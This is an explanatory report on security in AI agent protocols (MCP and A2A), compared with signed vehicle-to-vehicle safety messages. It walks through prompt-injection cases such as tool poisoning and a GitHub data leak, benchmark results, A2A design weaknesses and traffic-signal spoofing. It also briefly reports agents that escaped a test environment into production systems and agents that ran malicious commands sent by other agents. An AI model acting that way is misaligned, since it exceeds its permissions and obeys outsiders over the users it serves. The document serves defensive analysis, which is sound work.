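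Invariant compares the changed description to a software package that turns malicious in a later version, as the Postmark impostor did. It recommends that applications store a fingerprint of each approved description and check it before use, which would detect a change but not a description that was deceptive from the start. Under the specification, servers SHOULD notify clients that subscribe to changes in the tool list, but a notification is not a new approval. Applications could require a new approval and still let strangers offer tools, so this weakness comes from a design choice.

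Two days later, Invariant added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to send a WhatsApp message to the user's number. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the phone numbers of the user's contacts. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that an agent will read later.

The message was harder to get right than the description. The wording from the first experiment failed until Invariant adapted it to the format of the chat list. The company suggests that models may be less influenced by tool results than by tool descriptions, perhaps because of instruction-hierarchy training. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from one agent and two attacks. If it is correct, the training made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

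The last case, on 26 May, involved the official server of GitHub, the code-hosting service. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a demonstration, using accounts set up for the purpose, in which a user had one public project and several private ones. Anyone could report an issue in the public project, and the attacker planted instructions in such a report. The user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the report, collected information from the private projects and published it in the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

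Every tool in this case worked as its developers intended, and Invariant notes that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server alone. GitHub's server gave the agent all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, which Model Context Protocol explains as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A host that limited the agent to one project per session, as Invariant recommends, would have prevented the leak even if the model still obeyed the planted text. Whoever gave the agent access to everything at once is therefore partly responsible.

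In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking MCP calls that involve public projects for passwords and other credentials. This closes a common route for theft, but the check would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad in Invariant's demonstration, because neither looks like a credential.

Invariant sells security software for agents, and its demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they happen. The attacks also depended on users approving actions without looking closely. Claude Desktop, the application in the GitHub case, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose to allow all calls.

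### Agent Cards

In A2A, the same problem can arise before two agents exchange a task. An Agent Card includes written descriptions of the agent's skills. If an agent uses a model to compare several cards, the model reads text from every candidate, including those it will reject. A planted instruction in one card could make the model choose that agent or reveal something about the task. Exaggerated praise in a card could also influence the choice, even without an instruction.

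A signature would show who issued the card and that nobody had altered it since, but an attacker can sign a card that contains an instruction. A conventional program that compared only prices and standard skill codes would not follow the instruction, but it would miss a specialist whose skills didn't fit the codes.

Once the task starts, the remote agent sends messages and artifacts that may also enter the client's context. Filtering these by their wording is difficult because remote agents often make legitimate requests. An agent that reviews contracts may need a missing appendix, and its request is an instruction from an outsider that the client should probably follow. Whether the client should also send an unrelated contract depends on the task and the user's permission, not on how the request is worded.

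### Seven applications and four poisoned tools

Invariant tested only a few applications. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). They connected each one to a malicious server on their own machines, made harmless requests, and watched what happened.

The first poisoned tool was designed to make the agent read private files. Another was presented as having priority over all other tools so that it could log the user's requests. A third was meant to make the agent display a link with a hidden destination, and the fourth to make it download and run a script. The researchers called a result safe if the application prevented the attack, partial if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

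| Application | Model | Private files | Logging | Hidden link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
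| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven were partial and five were unsafe, four of them in Cursor. The two script failures are weaker evidence of injection than the others, because Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed". Some of the safe results are also less reassuring than they look. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which the researchers say cannot produce such links. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, the private files stayed private because the model refused to read them. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially.

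Huang and colleagues' tests show that the application has some effect on the results, but they can't separate that effect from the model's. The researchers conclude that the application matters more than the model, since the same model gave different results in different applications. However, the three applications that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone each had three safe results and one partial, differing only in which attack was partial. Cursor, which did worst, used a mixture of models.

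The researchers' recommendation to favour Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work is also debatable, because Cline failed one test outright, while Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI did not. A companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), rates Cline's risk as high because others had reported data theft and unauthorised code execution in it. Both judgements can be right, since Cline recognised the planted text in the file test and warned the user, but might not recognise a new trick. The file test reused Invariant's calculator almost word for word, seven months after Invariant had published it, so developers had time to prepare for it.

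### What a safety prompt changed

A warning in the context might protect a model from being misled by planted text. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a larger study, which added one attack to each of 245 tasks in areas such as finance, web search and software projects. Programs then checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether the attacker had achieved the intended goal. Across 13 models, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved their goal) ranged from 29.80% for Qwen3-235B to 48.16% for o4-mini.

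When the researchers put a short safety warning before each request, the overall attack success rate fell from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied widely between attacks. The warning reduced the success rates of credential theft and malicious code execution by about 21 percentage points each. But attacks that used a tool with a name similar to a trusted one succeeded about nine points more often, and biased descriptions that promoted a tool succeeded about seven points more often. This is probably because a model can recognise a request for passwords as dangerous, whereas choosing the wrong one of two similar tools looks like ordinary work. The warning is also more text in the same context, so, like AT&T's more complicated tones, it leaves the shared channel in place.

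The overall rate includes attacks other than prompt injection. In about an eighth of the tests, the researchers altered messages inside the host, for example by rewriting the user's request before the model saw it. These attacks succeeded 81.94% of the time, but a model that receives only the rewritten request has little chance of noticing the change. The tool poisoning results are more relevant here. Attacks that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 70.63% of the time, while other kinds of tool poisoning averaged 19.05%. Huang and colleagues cite another benchmark, MCPTox, in which tool poisoning succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against o1-mini. Differences this large reflect the choice of attacks and models as much as the general danger.

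Zong and colleagues also found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.572). They suggest that training a model to follow instructions precisely also makes it follow malicious ones. Alternatively, weak agents may resist more attacks because they get stuck before reaching the harmful step. Even the best model completed only 21.22% of its tasks, partly because nearly half the attacks were meant to make the task fail. The researchers suspect that finance tasks had a high attack success rate because agents took more steps, which gave the attacks more opportunities. Both explanations for the correlation could be true, and 13 models are too few to distinguish between them.

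All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that models improved even within 2025. Invariant's calculator attack worked on Cursor in April, but by November Claude Sonnet 4.5 was refusing a near copy of it in several applications. The problem still remained in June 2026, when Harvey (2026), in *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk*, reported that researchers at SafeBreach Labs had got Google's Gemini assistant to leak data through instructions hidden in a WhatsApp message. Gemini read the instructions in a notification, without the user having to click anything.

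Even a low success rate can be dangerous if attackers can try repeatedly. If a model obeys one planted message in a hundred and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a user might notice 300 strange messages, but an attacker could also send one message to each of 300 people. By contrast, after telephone networks adopted Signalling System 7, callers could not reach the control channel by whistling, however many times they tried.

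However, obeying a planted instruction does not always lead to harm. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes injection as the first step of a longer attack, which may then gain more privileges, establish itself in the system and spread to other systems. Defenders can interrupt these later steps even if the injection succeeds.

### Typed fields around free text

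MCP messages contain typed fields as well as prose. A schema can require a temperature to be a number, and a program can reject anything else. For some fields, this provides the boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. The specification's example of a weather tool returns a temperature, a humidity and a description of the conditions. An attacker can put a false number in the first two fields but not a sentence. The description accepts any text, including a planted instruction. A stricter schema could prevent this by limiting the description to a fixed list, such as "sunny", "cloudy" and "rain".

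The protection works only if the host checks the fields and keeps other text from the tool out of the context. Output schemas are optional in MCP. If a tool has one, its server MUST follow it, and clients SHOULD check the output against it but are not required to. Tools that return structured data SHOULD also return it as plain text so that older software can use it. If a host checks the structured version but gives the model the text version, the model receives unchecked text.

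Typed inputs limit what the model can send, but the server's operator defines them. Invariant's calculator needed only two numbers. Its malicious description worked because the tool also had a text input that could hold the stolen files, and the schema accepted them as valid text. A schema therefore protects better against malicious third-party text passing through a trustworthy server than against a malicious server operator.

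A value can also pass schema validation and still be wrong. In an example from Zong and colleagues, a user asked about holdings of Johnson & Johnson shares, and a poisoned description made the agent look up Tesla instead. Schema validation could not detect the switch because it could check only the form of the stock symbol, and both companies' symbols fit the field. Only the user's request showed which company was correct.

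MCP also has typed labels for tools, called annotations. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or interacting with the outside world, for example. A true-or-false label cannot carry an instruction, but a dishonest server can set it falsely. When the maintainers discussed the idea, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The specification now requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A host could still use labels from a trusted server to demand more approvals after the agent has read outside text, but as Model Context Protocol acknowledges, the labels do not make the model itself resist injection.

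Fixed fields can restore the boundary completely only when the task needs no free text. A weather tool can return numbers and codes without losing much, but an agent that summarises emails or fixes reported bugs has to read what strangers wrote. A traffic camera that uses a general model might obey a sign that someone holds up to it, so Schneier suggests using a narrower system that can only read number plates. Developers can also design an agent so that the model reading untrusted text cannot act on it, though this limits what the agent can do.

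## Identity and delegation between agents

A company whose agent sends a contract to another firm's agent for review relies on three claims: that the reviewing agent's Agent Card comes from the firm it names, that the agent has the skills listed on the card, and that any later request for more files is on behalf of the person who started the task. A digital signature can show where the card came from, but not whether the agent has those skills or on whose behalf it makes a later request.

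### What a signature on a card proves

An A2A client usually fetches a card from a standard address on the remote firm's website or finds it in a catalogue. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, calls the card the client's only source of truth about a remote agent, since it specifies where to send tasks and how to log in. Someone who substitutes a false card can therefore divert tasks. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes a version of this attack called shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

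The encrypted web connection lets a client confirm which website it has reached. A signature protects the card after it leaves that website, for example when a catalogue stores a copy. The publisher computes the signature from the card's contents and a private key that nobody else has. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the contents.

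Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. However, a signed card can include the web address of the public key used to verify it, and an impostor can publish both the card and the key. A client that simply uses the key at that address learns only that the card's author also controls the key. To establish who the author is, the client must get the key from a source it already trusts or confirm that the address belongs to the right firm. Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to give that firm any work.

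AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, offers a signed "Agent Badge" that others can verify even if they have never dealt with the publisher. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) states that verifying a badge shows where it came from, but that trusting its issuer is a separate decision.

People can also mistake one agent for another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns about dashboards that identify agents by a name field the agents fill in themselves. A compromised agent could use this field to present its output as a trusted agent's work.

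### Eleven weaknesses under full compliance

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in A2A that remain even under full compliance, with every card signed and verified. They used language models to extract 929 statements from version 1.0.0 of the specification, each recording a definition or a rule, and checked them against the original text. Of these, 283 described a possible state of an exchange between agents or a transition between states.

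The researchers combined these statements into a state machine, a map of everything that can happen between reading a card and finishing a task. After they removed duplicates, it had 37 states, such as "working" or "waiting for authorisation", and 76 transitions between them. A language model then searched the map for risky paths, such as a sensitive step without a permission check.

Five searches produced 17 candidate weaknesses. An automated review traced each attack through the map, looked for any rule that would prevent it, and rejected one candidate. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They removed one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevented, which left 11.

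| Stage | Weakness | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skills | An agent wins tasks by claiming skills it lacks |
| Discovery | No clear rule on which signing keys to trust | A client accepts an impostor's signature |
| Starting a task | Contexts without an owner | One client reads or distorts another's conversation |
| Running a task | Updates after revocation | A client keeps receiving updates after losing access |
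| Running a task | Results sent in pieces | A client can't tell whether a result is intact |
| Running a task | Simultaneous requests | A task changes between the permission check and the action |
| Running a task | Unverified notification addresses | An agent sends updates to the wrong party |
| Interruption | Expanding permissions | An approval ends up covering more than the approver intended |
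| Interruption | Identity lost along a chain | Nobody can verify who started a task or who needs access |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for each other indefinitely |
| Interruption | No time limit | A paused task never ends |

None of the eleven weaknesses depends on a language model. The method made this likely, because a state machine shows which messages the parties may send but not how a model interprets them. Ten follow from design choices in the standard, since better rules could remove them and still let strangers join. For instance, a time limit would end abandoned tasks. Unverified skills are the exception, because no rule can make an agent's claims about its skills true.

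For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it to find attacks. In two runs, it proposed nine attacks, and the same review rejected all of them, mostly because existing rules prohibited them. The map seems to have helped, although two runs are a small sample. One full run of the method cost about $41 in model fees, so A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat it for each new version. An earlier study of mobile-phone protocols needed about 2,800 hours of expert labelling.

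The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. The method's precision was 73.3%, meaning that 11 of the 15 distinct candidates were real. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of all real weaknesses that the method found, was 84.6%. That is the score one gets if the share found is 100%:

2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

The calculation thus assumes that A2A has no other weaknesses of this kind. Nobody knows how many the method missed.

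The count also depends on what one considers a weakness. A2A leaves many decisions about permissions to each agent's developers, and AGNTCY says it deliberately limits what it defines. Lotfi and colleagues counted a missing rule as a weakness even where a standard vaguely left the matter to developers. Some companies grant access by user and others by role, project or organisation, so a standard that imposed one system would suit few of them. This is a good argument for A2A's approach, but only where one company can solve the problem by itself.

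### Conversations without an owner

An A2A agent can store a conversation across several tasks. The agent usually assigns the conversation a context ID, which the client sends back with each new message. Microsoft (2026) compares this ID to a thread identifier. The stored conversation may include the user's preferences, past approvals and business data.

A2A requires an agent to check whether a client may access a task, but according to Lotfi and colleagues, it has no such rule for contexts. A client that has logged in to its own account and knows another client's context ID can start a new task in that client's conversation. The agent's answer may then reveal the original client's data. The intruder's messages also become part of the history, so they can distort later answers to the original client.

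An intruder must first learn the ID, which is difficult if the agent generates long random IDs and keeps them private. But A2A also lets agents accept IDs created by clients, which may be easier to guess.

The proposed fix records which client created each context and rejects messages from any other client unless the owner has shared the context. Strangers could still use the agent with this fix in place, so the weakness comes from a design choice in the standard.

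It is debatable whether the rule is missing. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that servers MUST perform authorisation checks on every request, and it extends access limits to "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. But it also lets each agent define its own access boundaries, so an agent whose boundaries ignore contexts could still comply. An explicit rule would remove the ambiguity, but operators do not have to wait for one, because an agent can check ownership on its own.

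At least one official library did not make this check. In *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, A2A project contributor amit-raut reported confirming the flaw in version 0.3.25 of the Python SDK and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. That version predates A2A 1.0, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the flaw is now, but it shows that the flaw existed in real code.

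MCP has had similar trouble with long-running tasks. According to the security company Mindgard, a proposal for these tasks stated that servers MUST check a client's permission on each task request, but the sentence was missing from the specification published on 28 July 2026.

### Identity lost along a chain

AGNTCY gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and to fix the problem if that is safe. This coordinating agent passes the job to a specialist agent, which finds that it needs to restart a payment service. The restart requires approval, so the specialist pauses its task and asks for authorisation. The coordinating agent also pauses its task and passes the request to the engineer.

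A2A identifies the two parties on each connection, but not everyone in the chain. The specialist agent can identify the coordinating agent that contacted it but has no proof that the engineer started the work. When the coordinating agent sends the engineer an approval request, the engineer has no proof of which agent needs the approval. The specialist's request normally includes an explanation, but this is ordinary text that any agent along the way could rewrite.

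Lotfi and colleagues consider what happens if a dishonest agent sits between the coordinating agent and the specialist. If the specialist needs a password or access token for an outside service, its request travels up the chain, and the user obtains the credential and sends it back down. The dishonest agent can copy the credential and use it later for something else. The service that issued it couldn't have prevented this, because A2A did not provide a way for the service to learn who had started the task or which agent needed access.

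A2A recommends that agents receive credentials directly over a secure channel, and that any credential passed through the chain work only for the agent that requested it. If everyone followed this advice, the dishonest agent would get no credential it could use. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the advice is unenforceable in a long chain because the protocol never identifies the agent that made the request. Their argument is convincing for agents with no prior relationship, but less so for agents within one company, which can agree on their own way to identify each other.

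The proposed repair is a signed token that names the person who started the task and each agent in the chain. Every authorisation request would have to include it, so that the user and the credential's issuer could see who was asking. A company can't solve the problem alone, because one agent that drops the token breaks the chain for every agent after it. The case for a binding rule is therefore stronger here than it is for contexts. The identity is missing because of how the standard is designed. Some risk would remain under any rule, though, since a correctly identified agent can still misuse data it needs for its work.

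A newer draft of the A2A specification, which AGNTCY quotes, warns developers about the related problem of expanding permissions but leaves the solution to them. Under the draft, A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents may not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task unless the developer, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension has specified that it does.

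AGNTCY has sketched a token that would provide the missing details. In the checkout example, it would name the engineer, the agents, the task, the restart, the one payment service and an expiry time. AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet. Under a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, an existing design called transaction tokens would carry a user's identity and permissions along a chain of A2A agents. AGNTCY describes transaction tokens as a solution within a single trust domain, so agents at unrelated firms may need something more.

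Even a complete token can't express everything the engineer wanted. The payment service can check that the engineer approved a restart, but no program can reliably check whether the restart serves the original request to fix the checkout safely. The engineer has to judge that before approving it.

### Skills that nobody has checked

An Agent Card describes each skill with a name, a description and tags. Ghumare notes that A2A does not define what these words mean, so a client has to use a model to match tasks to agents or keep its own list. The security company LevelBlue describes a typical system in which a host agent assesses the available agents and sends each task to the one that seems most qualified.

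Lotfi and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent claims expertise in a sensitive field, accepts a task containing confidential data, copies the data and returns an invented result. All its messages follow A2A's rules, so the protocol reports no error. Other agents may then base their work on the result.

The researchers propose that an independent assessor could sign a time-limited statement that an agent has a particular skill. Before delegating a sensitive task, clients would have to verify this statement using an assessor's key that they already trusted, not one suggested by the agent's card. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) similarly proposes using signed credentials to show qualifications, certifications or regulatory status.

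Such a statement would make false claims harder, but it can't guarantee honest work, because an operator could have a good model assessed and then switch to a cheaper one. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does not cover what an agent does while it runs. Human contractors pose the same problem, which professional licences reduce but don't solve. The risk of false skill claims is therefore inherent in open coordination, although A2A's lack of a standard way to attach an assessment is a design choice.

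### From the specification to working software

Lotfi and colleagues also built formal models for the weaknesses involving contexts, chains and skills, using Alloy and TLA+. These languages describe a system precisely enough for a computer to search its possible behaviours for one that breaks a given rule. Each model included A2A's existing protections, but the computer still found a violation. The rule held once the researchers added their proposed repair.

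The models make it less likely that the researchers overlooked an existing safeguard or proposed a repair with an obvious gap. But the researchers based the models on their own reading of the specification. For example, if the specification's general rule about authorisation covers contexts, a model that leaves this out will show a weakness that a compliant agent doesn't have. The model for skills also can't show whether an assessor is competent.

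The researchers reported the two weaknesses they considered most severe, unowned contexts and lost identity, to A2A's maintainers and suggested repairs. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the researchers say they are working with it to address both in the specification. This suggests the committee takes the findings seriously, but leaves open which repairs it will accept.

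Analysing a specification can't show how many deployed systems are vulnerable, because developers may do more than it requires. For example, in MuleSoft's product documentation, *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that coordinates others) generates its own context ID for the requests it receives, so an ID stolen from one conversation doesn't identify the next one in the chain.

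Developers may also do less than the specification requires. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* describes a flaw in A2A's official Java SDK that let clients find out whether a task existed even if they had no right to see it, which the specification already prohibited. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw, but its check for reading tasks still allows access if the developer has not set up an authorisation provider. A study that assumes full compliance would miss both problems.

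*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports 35 findings from analyzing the specifications and formal models of several agent protocols. Tests of actual software confirmed 12 of them. The other 23 may still matter to developers who write new software from the same specifications, but the lack of confirmation is a good reason not to assume that every A2A product has all eleven A2A weaknesses.

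### A genuine token at the wrong service

An access token is a string of characters that a login service issues and other services accept as proof of permission. Suppose an employee named Maria lets her expenses agent collect her receipts from another firm's agent. Her company's login service issues a token for this purpose, with her name and a valid signature, but the token doesn't specify where it may be used. The other firm keeps a copy and sends it to the company's payroll agent with a request for Maria's salary history. The payroll agent finds that the token is genuine and names a real employee, so it retrieves her salary records from a database that the other firm can't access and sends them back.

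The payroll agent has become a confused deputy, although nobody forged the token. The company could have prevented the leak by issuing a token that named the receipts agent as its only valid recipient. The payroll agent would then have seen that the token named another service and refused the request. This restriction works only if every service checks the named recipient.

A thief can still use a stolen token at the recipient it names. Lotfi and colleagues therefore recommend also tying each token to its sender, who has to prove possession of a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Conventional programs need the same precautions, and a system that takes these precautions can still let strangers join, so a confused deputy of this kind results from a choice about how to issue and check tokens.

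These restrictions don't help if an attacker gets the payroll agent to misuse its own token, for example through planted text. A narrower token would limit the damage. AGNTCY distinguishes between standing authority, which lets an agent use certain tools for any task, and authority for a single task, which ends when the task does. If the payroll agent has permission to read only the one salary record its task requires, it can't leak the others.

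AGNTCY argues for narrower authority by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents working on a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This supports the argument only partly. A narrower token would not have fixed the previously unknown software flaw that the agents exploited to escape, but it might have limited what they could do afterwards.

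### Requests from other agents

Verifying that a request comes from a known agent can create a new problem if the model then trusts the request too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci and colleagues tested systems in which one agent asked another to run a malicious command. Every model they tested ran it, including models that had refused such a command when it came from a user or a document. The systems still answered users' questions correctly, so users had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

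The receiving agent had a tool for running commands, so it may have treated the request as part of its normal job. The models accepted requests from a colleague in that role, but they might have been less likely to accept them from an unfamiliar agent from another company. The 100% rate may not hold for newer models.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes systems where agents carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without verifying them independently. An attacker who compromises a minor agent can use it to send instructions to the others. The survey cites an experiment in which one malicious image, given to a single agent, spread to more than a million others. Each compromised agent passed the attack on in its ordinary messages, so the attacker didn't need access to the connections between agents.

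A conventional program that accepted only a fixed set of harmless commands would reject any other command, however the request was worded. Agents' excessive trust in each other therefore comes from how models process text, but developers increase the danger if they let an agent run any command that another agent requests, without further checks.

Another approach is to judge agents by their behaviour. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) combines a filter for suspicious messages with a record of each agent's conduct. The system removes an agent if the filter has flagged more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 queries. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 1.8%, and the system did not flag any agent when there was no attack.

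These results are impressive against agents that attack persistently. An agent that behaved well 19 times out of 20 would stay far below the threshold, so the system would depend on the filter to catch the one harmful message. A newly joined agent would have no record.

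## Vehicle-to-everything messages: signed but possibly false

A car that receives a radio warning from another car usually has no record of the sender either, and no time to investigate. V2X designers therefore planned from the start for every safety message to be signed, whereas A2A makes signing Agent Cards optional for publishers. V2X receivers mostly read fixed fields, so prompt injection is rarely a problem. The remaining problem is that a properly identified sender can still send false messages.

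### Ten messages a second

In the United States, the main V2X message is the basic safety message. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), vehicles broadcast it ten times a second with their position, speed, heading and brake status. The message also includes the time and the vehicle's recent path.

Europe's equivalent is the cooperative awareness message, which a car may send up to ten times a second. A separate message type reports emergencies. Two competing radio technologies, one based on Wi-Fi and the other on mobile phone networks, carry the same kinds of message, so choosing one over the other does not keep false data out.

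*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault et al., 2018) describes the security design that carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. It cites an estimate that V2X messages could prevent 80% of crashes in which no driver is impaired. The risk assessment assumed that a message would only trigger a warning and never control the car. On that assumption, a false message could not directly cause a crash. The main danger was that drivers would get too many false warnings and switch the system off, which would make it useless to everyone else as well.

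### From enrolment to revocation

The IEEE 1609.2 standard defines how to sign V2X messages and what a certificate contains. A certificate is a small file, signed by an authority, that confirms the holder of a particular key may take part. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) issues these certificates and withdraws them from cars that misbehave.

A car's radio unit enrols once, in a secure setting, at the start of its service life. If it is an approved model, an authority gives it an enrolment certificate, which works like a passport. The unit also receives the certificates of the authorities it should trust. It does not sign its safety messages with the enrolment certificate, because anyone with a radio receiver could then track the car.

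The car uses its enrollment certificate to request pseudonym certificates, which show that the sender is an approved device without identifying it. Brecht and colleagues recommend at least 20 for each week, all valid for the whole week, with a supply for one to three years. At 20 per week, a three-year supply is 3,120 certificates. An earlier trial used a different certificate for every five minutes of the year, which would have required more than 300,000 for three years. That was too many to store in a car's memory, and over 95% of them would have expired unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

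Even at 20 certificates per vehicle per week, 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest comparable system, which serves payment cards, issues fewer than ten billion.

To avoid creating and sending thousands of keys, the car sends one public value from which the system derives the rest. The car picks a secret number *a* and sends A = *a*G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing A from *a* is easy, but working backwards is practically impossible. For certificate number *i*, a registration authority adds f(*i*)G, using a function f that the car also knows, and a certificate authority adds a random number c(*i*) times G:

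public key = A + f(*i*)G + c(*i*)G

private key = *a* + f(*i*) + c(*i*)

Only the car has *a*, so only the car can compute the private keys. Splitting the work between two authorities also protects the driver's privacy. The registration authority knows which car made each request but can't read the finished certificates. It shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on, so the certificate authority writes the certificates without knowing which car will get them. Separate organisations have to run the two authorities, because a single operator could combine their information and link certificates to cars.

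On the road, the car signs each message with one of the week's keys and switches keys periodically, for example every five minutes. A receiver verifies the signature, traces the certificate back to an authority it trusts, and checks that nobody has revoked it. It decides whether to warn the driver only after these checks.

Revocation starts with reports from other cars. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that reports its position as three metres to the left of where it is, which sets off warnings in oncoming cars. Those cars send the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority. If the authority confirms the problem, it has to cancel every certificate the vehicle holds. However, a list naming each one would soon become too long to distribute.

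The SCMS solves this with a number in each certificate called a linkage value, which it derives from two secret seeds held by two separate organisations. Each organisation computes a new seed every week from the previous one:

s(*i*) = H(s(*i* − 1))

Here H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. (The full version also includes the organisation's identifier.) To revoke a car, the authority publishes both of its seeds for the current week. Every other car can then calculate the linkage values of all the revoked car's current and future certificates and ignore messages that use them. Nobody can calculate earlier seeds from these, so publishing them doesn't reveal where the car went before that week. A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes up about 400 kilobytes.

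The list still has to reach cars that are rarely online. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a list sent from a single roadside transmitter spread through the Zurich area within a few hours as passing cars relayed it. Until a car has the new list, it accepts the revoked sender's messages as valid. The bigger gap is in the first step, detection. The SCMS can revoke a sender of false messages only after some other program has detected them, and its designers left the detection methods to other researchers.

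### One car posing as twenty

A car with twenty certificates valid at the same time has twenty valid identities. Someone who takes control of its signing keys could send messages as twenty different vehicles and, for instance, simulate a traffic jam. This is a Sybil attack. A receiver can't tell from the certificates that all twenty belong to one car, because the system is designed partly to hide that.

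If each car's certificates were valid one after another, the car would have only one identity at a time, but that scheme needed more than 300,000 certificates. Brecht and colleagues knowingly accepted some risk of Sybil attacks in return for privacy at a reasonable cost. They also assumed that secure hardware in the car would protect the keys.

The SCMS allows limited accountability afterwards. The misbehaviour authority can ask one of the organisations that hold the seeds whether two certificates belong to the same car, and the organisation can answer only yes or no. Brecht and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests and regularly auditing the records, so that the authority can't use investigations to track drivers. This helps to identify a Sybil attacker eventually, but a driver approaching twenty imaginary cars has to react long before an investigation ends.

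A permanent identifier in every message would let receivers notice a Sybil attack immediately, but it would also let anyone with enough receivers log where each car goes. The pseudonyms protect privacy only partly. Someone who records all of a car's messages can reconstruct its route, and if the car reuses a certificate within a week, the trips that share that certificate can be linked.

The system's designers chose rules that create this risk. Other rules would remove it and still let strangers' cars exchange messages, but the choice was reasonable because every alternative the designers considered would have either reduced drivers' privacy or cost them money.

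### A queue that does not exist

An attacker may not need more than one identity. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies a traffic-light controller developed for the US Department of Transportation. The controller uses safety messages to estimate when each car will arrive at an intersection, then times the lights to minimise total delay. It reduced delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections in Arizona and California.

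The researchers assumed that the SCMS worked perfectly and that the attacker controlled one car with valid certificates and could falsify only its reported position and speed. They tested the possible false reports in simulated traffic and found that a single car could increase the total delay by up to 68.1%. If drivers would lose 100 hours at an ordinary intersection, the controller reduces this to 73.4 hours. The attack can then raise it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4 hours, which is more than drivers would lose without the controller.

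One car among a hundred or more could have an outsized effect because the controller planned no more than two stages of the lights ahead. It had to finish its plan within about five to seven seconds, and the roadside computers were too slow to plan further. With so short a plan, the controller prioritized serving every known car, so the last car due to arrive could determine the timing for everyone.

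Planning five stages ahead almost removes this weakness, but only if nearly every car has a V2X radio. When fewer than 95% do, the controller uses the messages it receives to estimate where the other cars are. A false message can make it infer a whole queue of nonexistent cars without radios. Checking signatures can't expose these cars as fake, because cars without radios send no messages to check.

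Chen and colleagues tested practical versions of the attacks in a simulation of a real intersection, using traffic they had filmed and counted for an hour. The table shows how much the total delay rose.

| Cars with V2X radios | Two stages planned (default) | Five stages planned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

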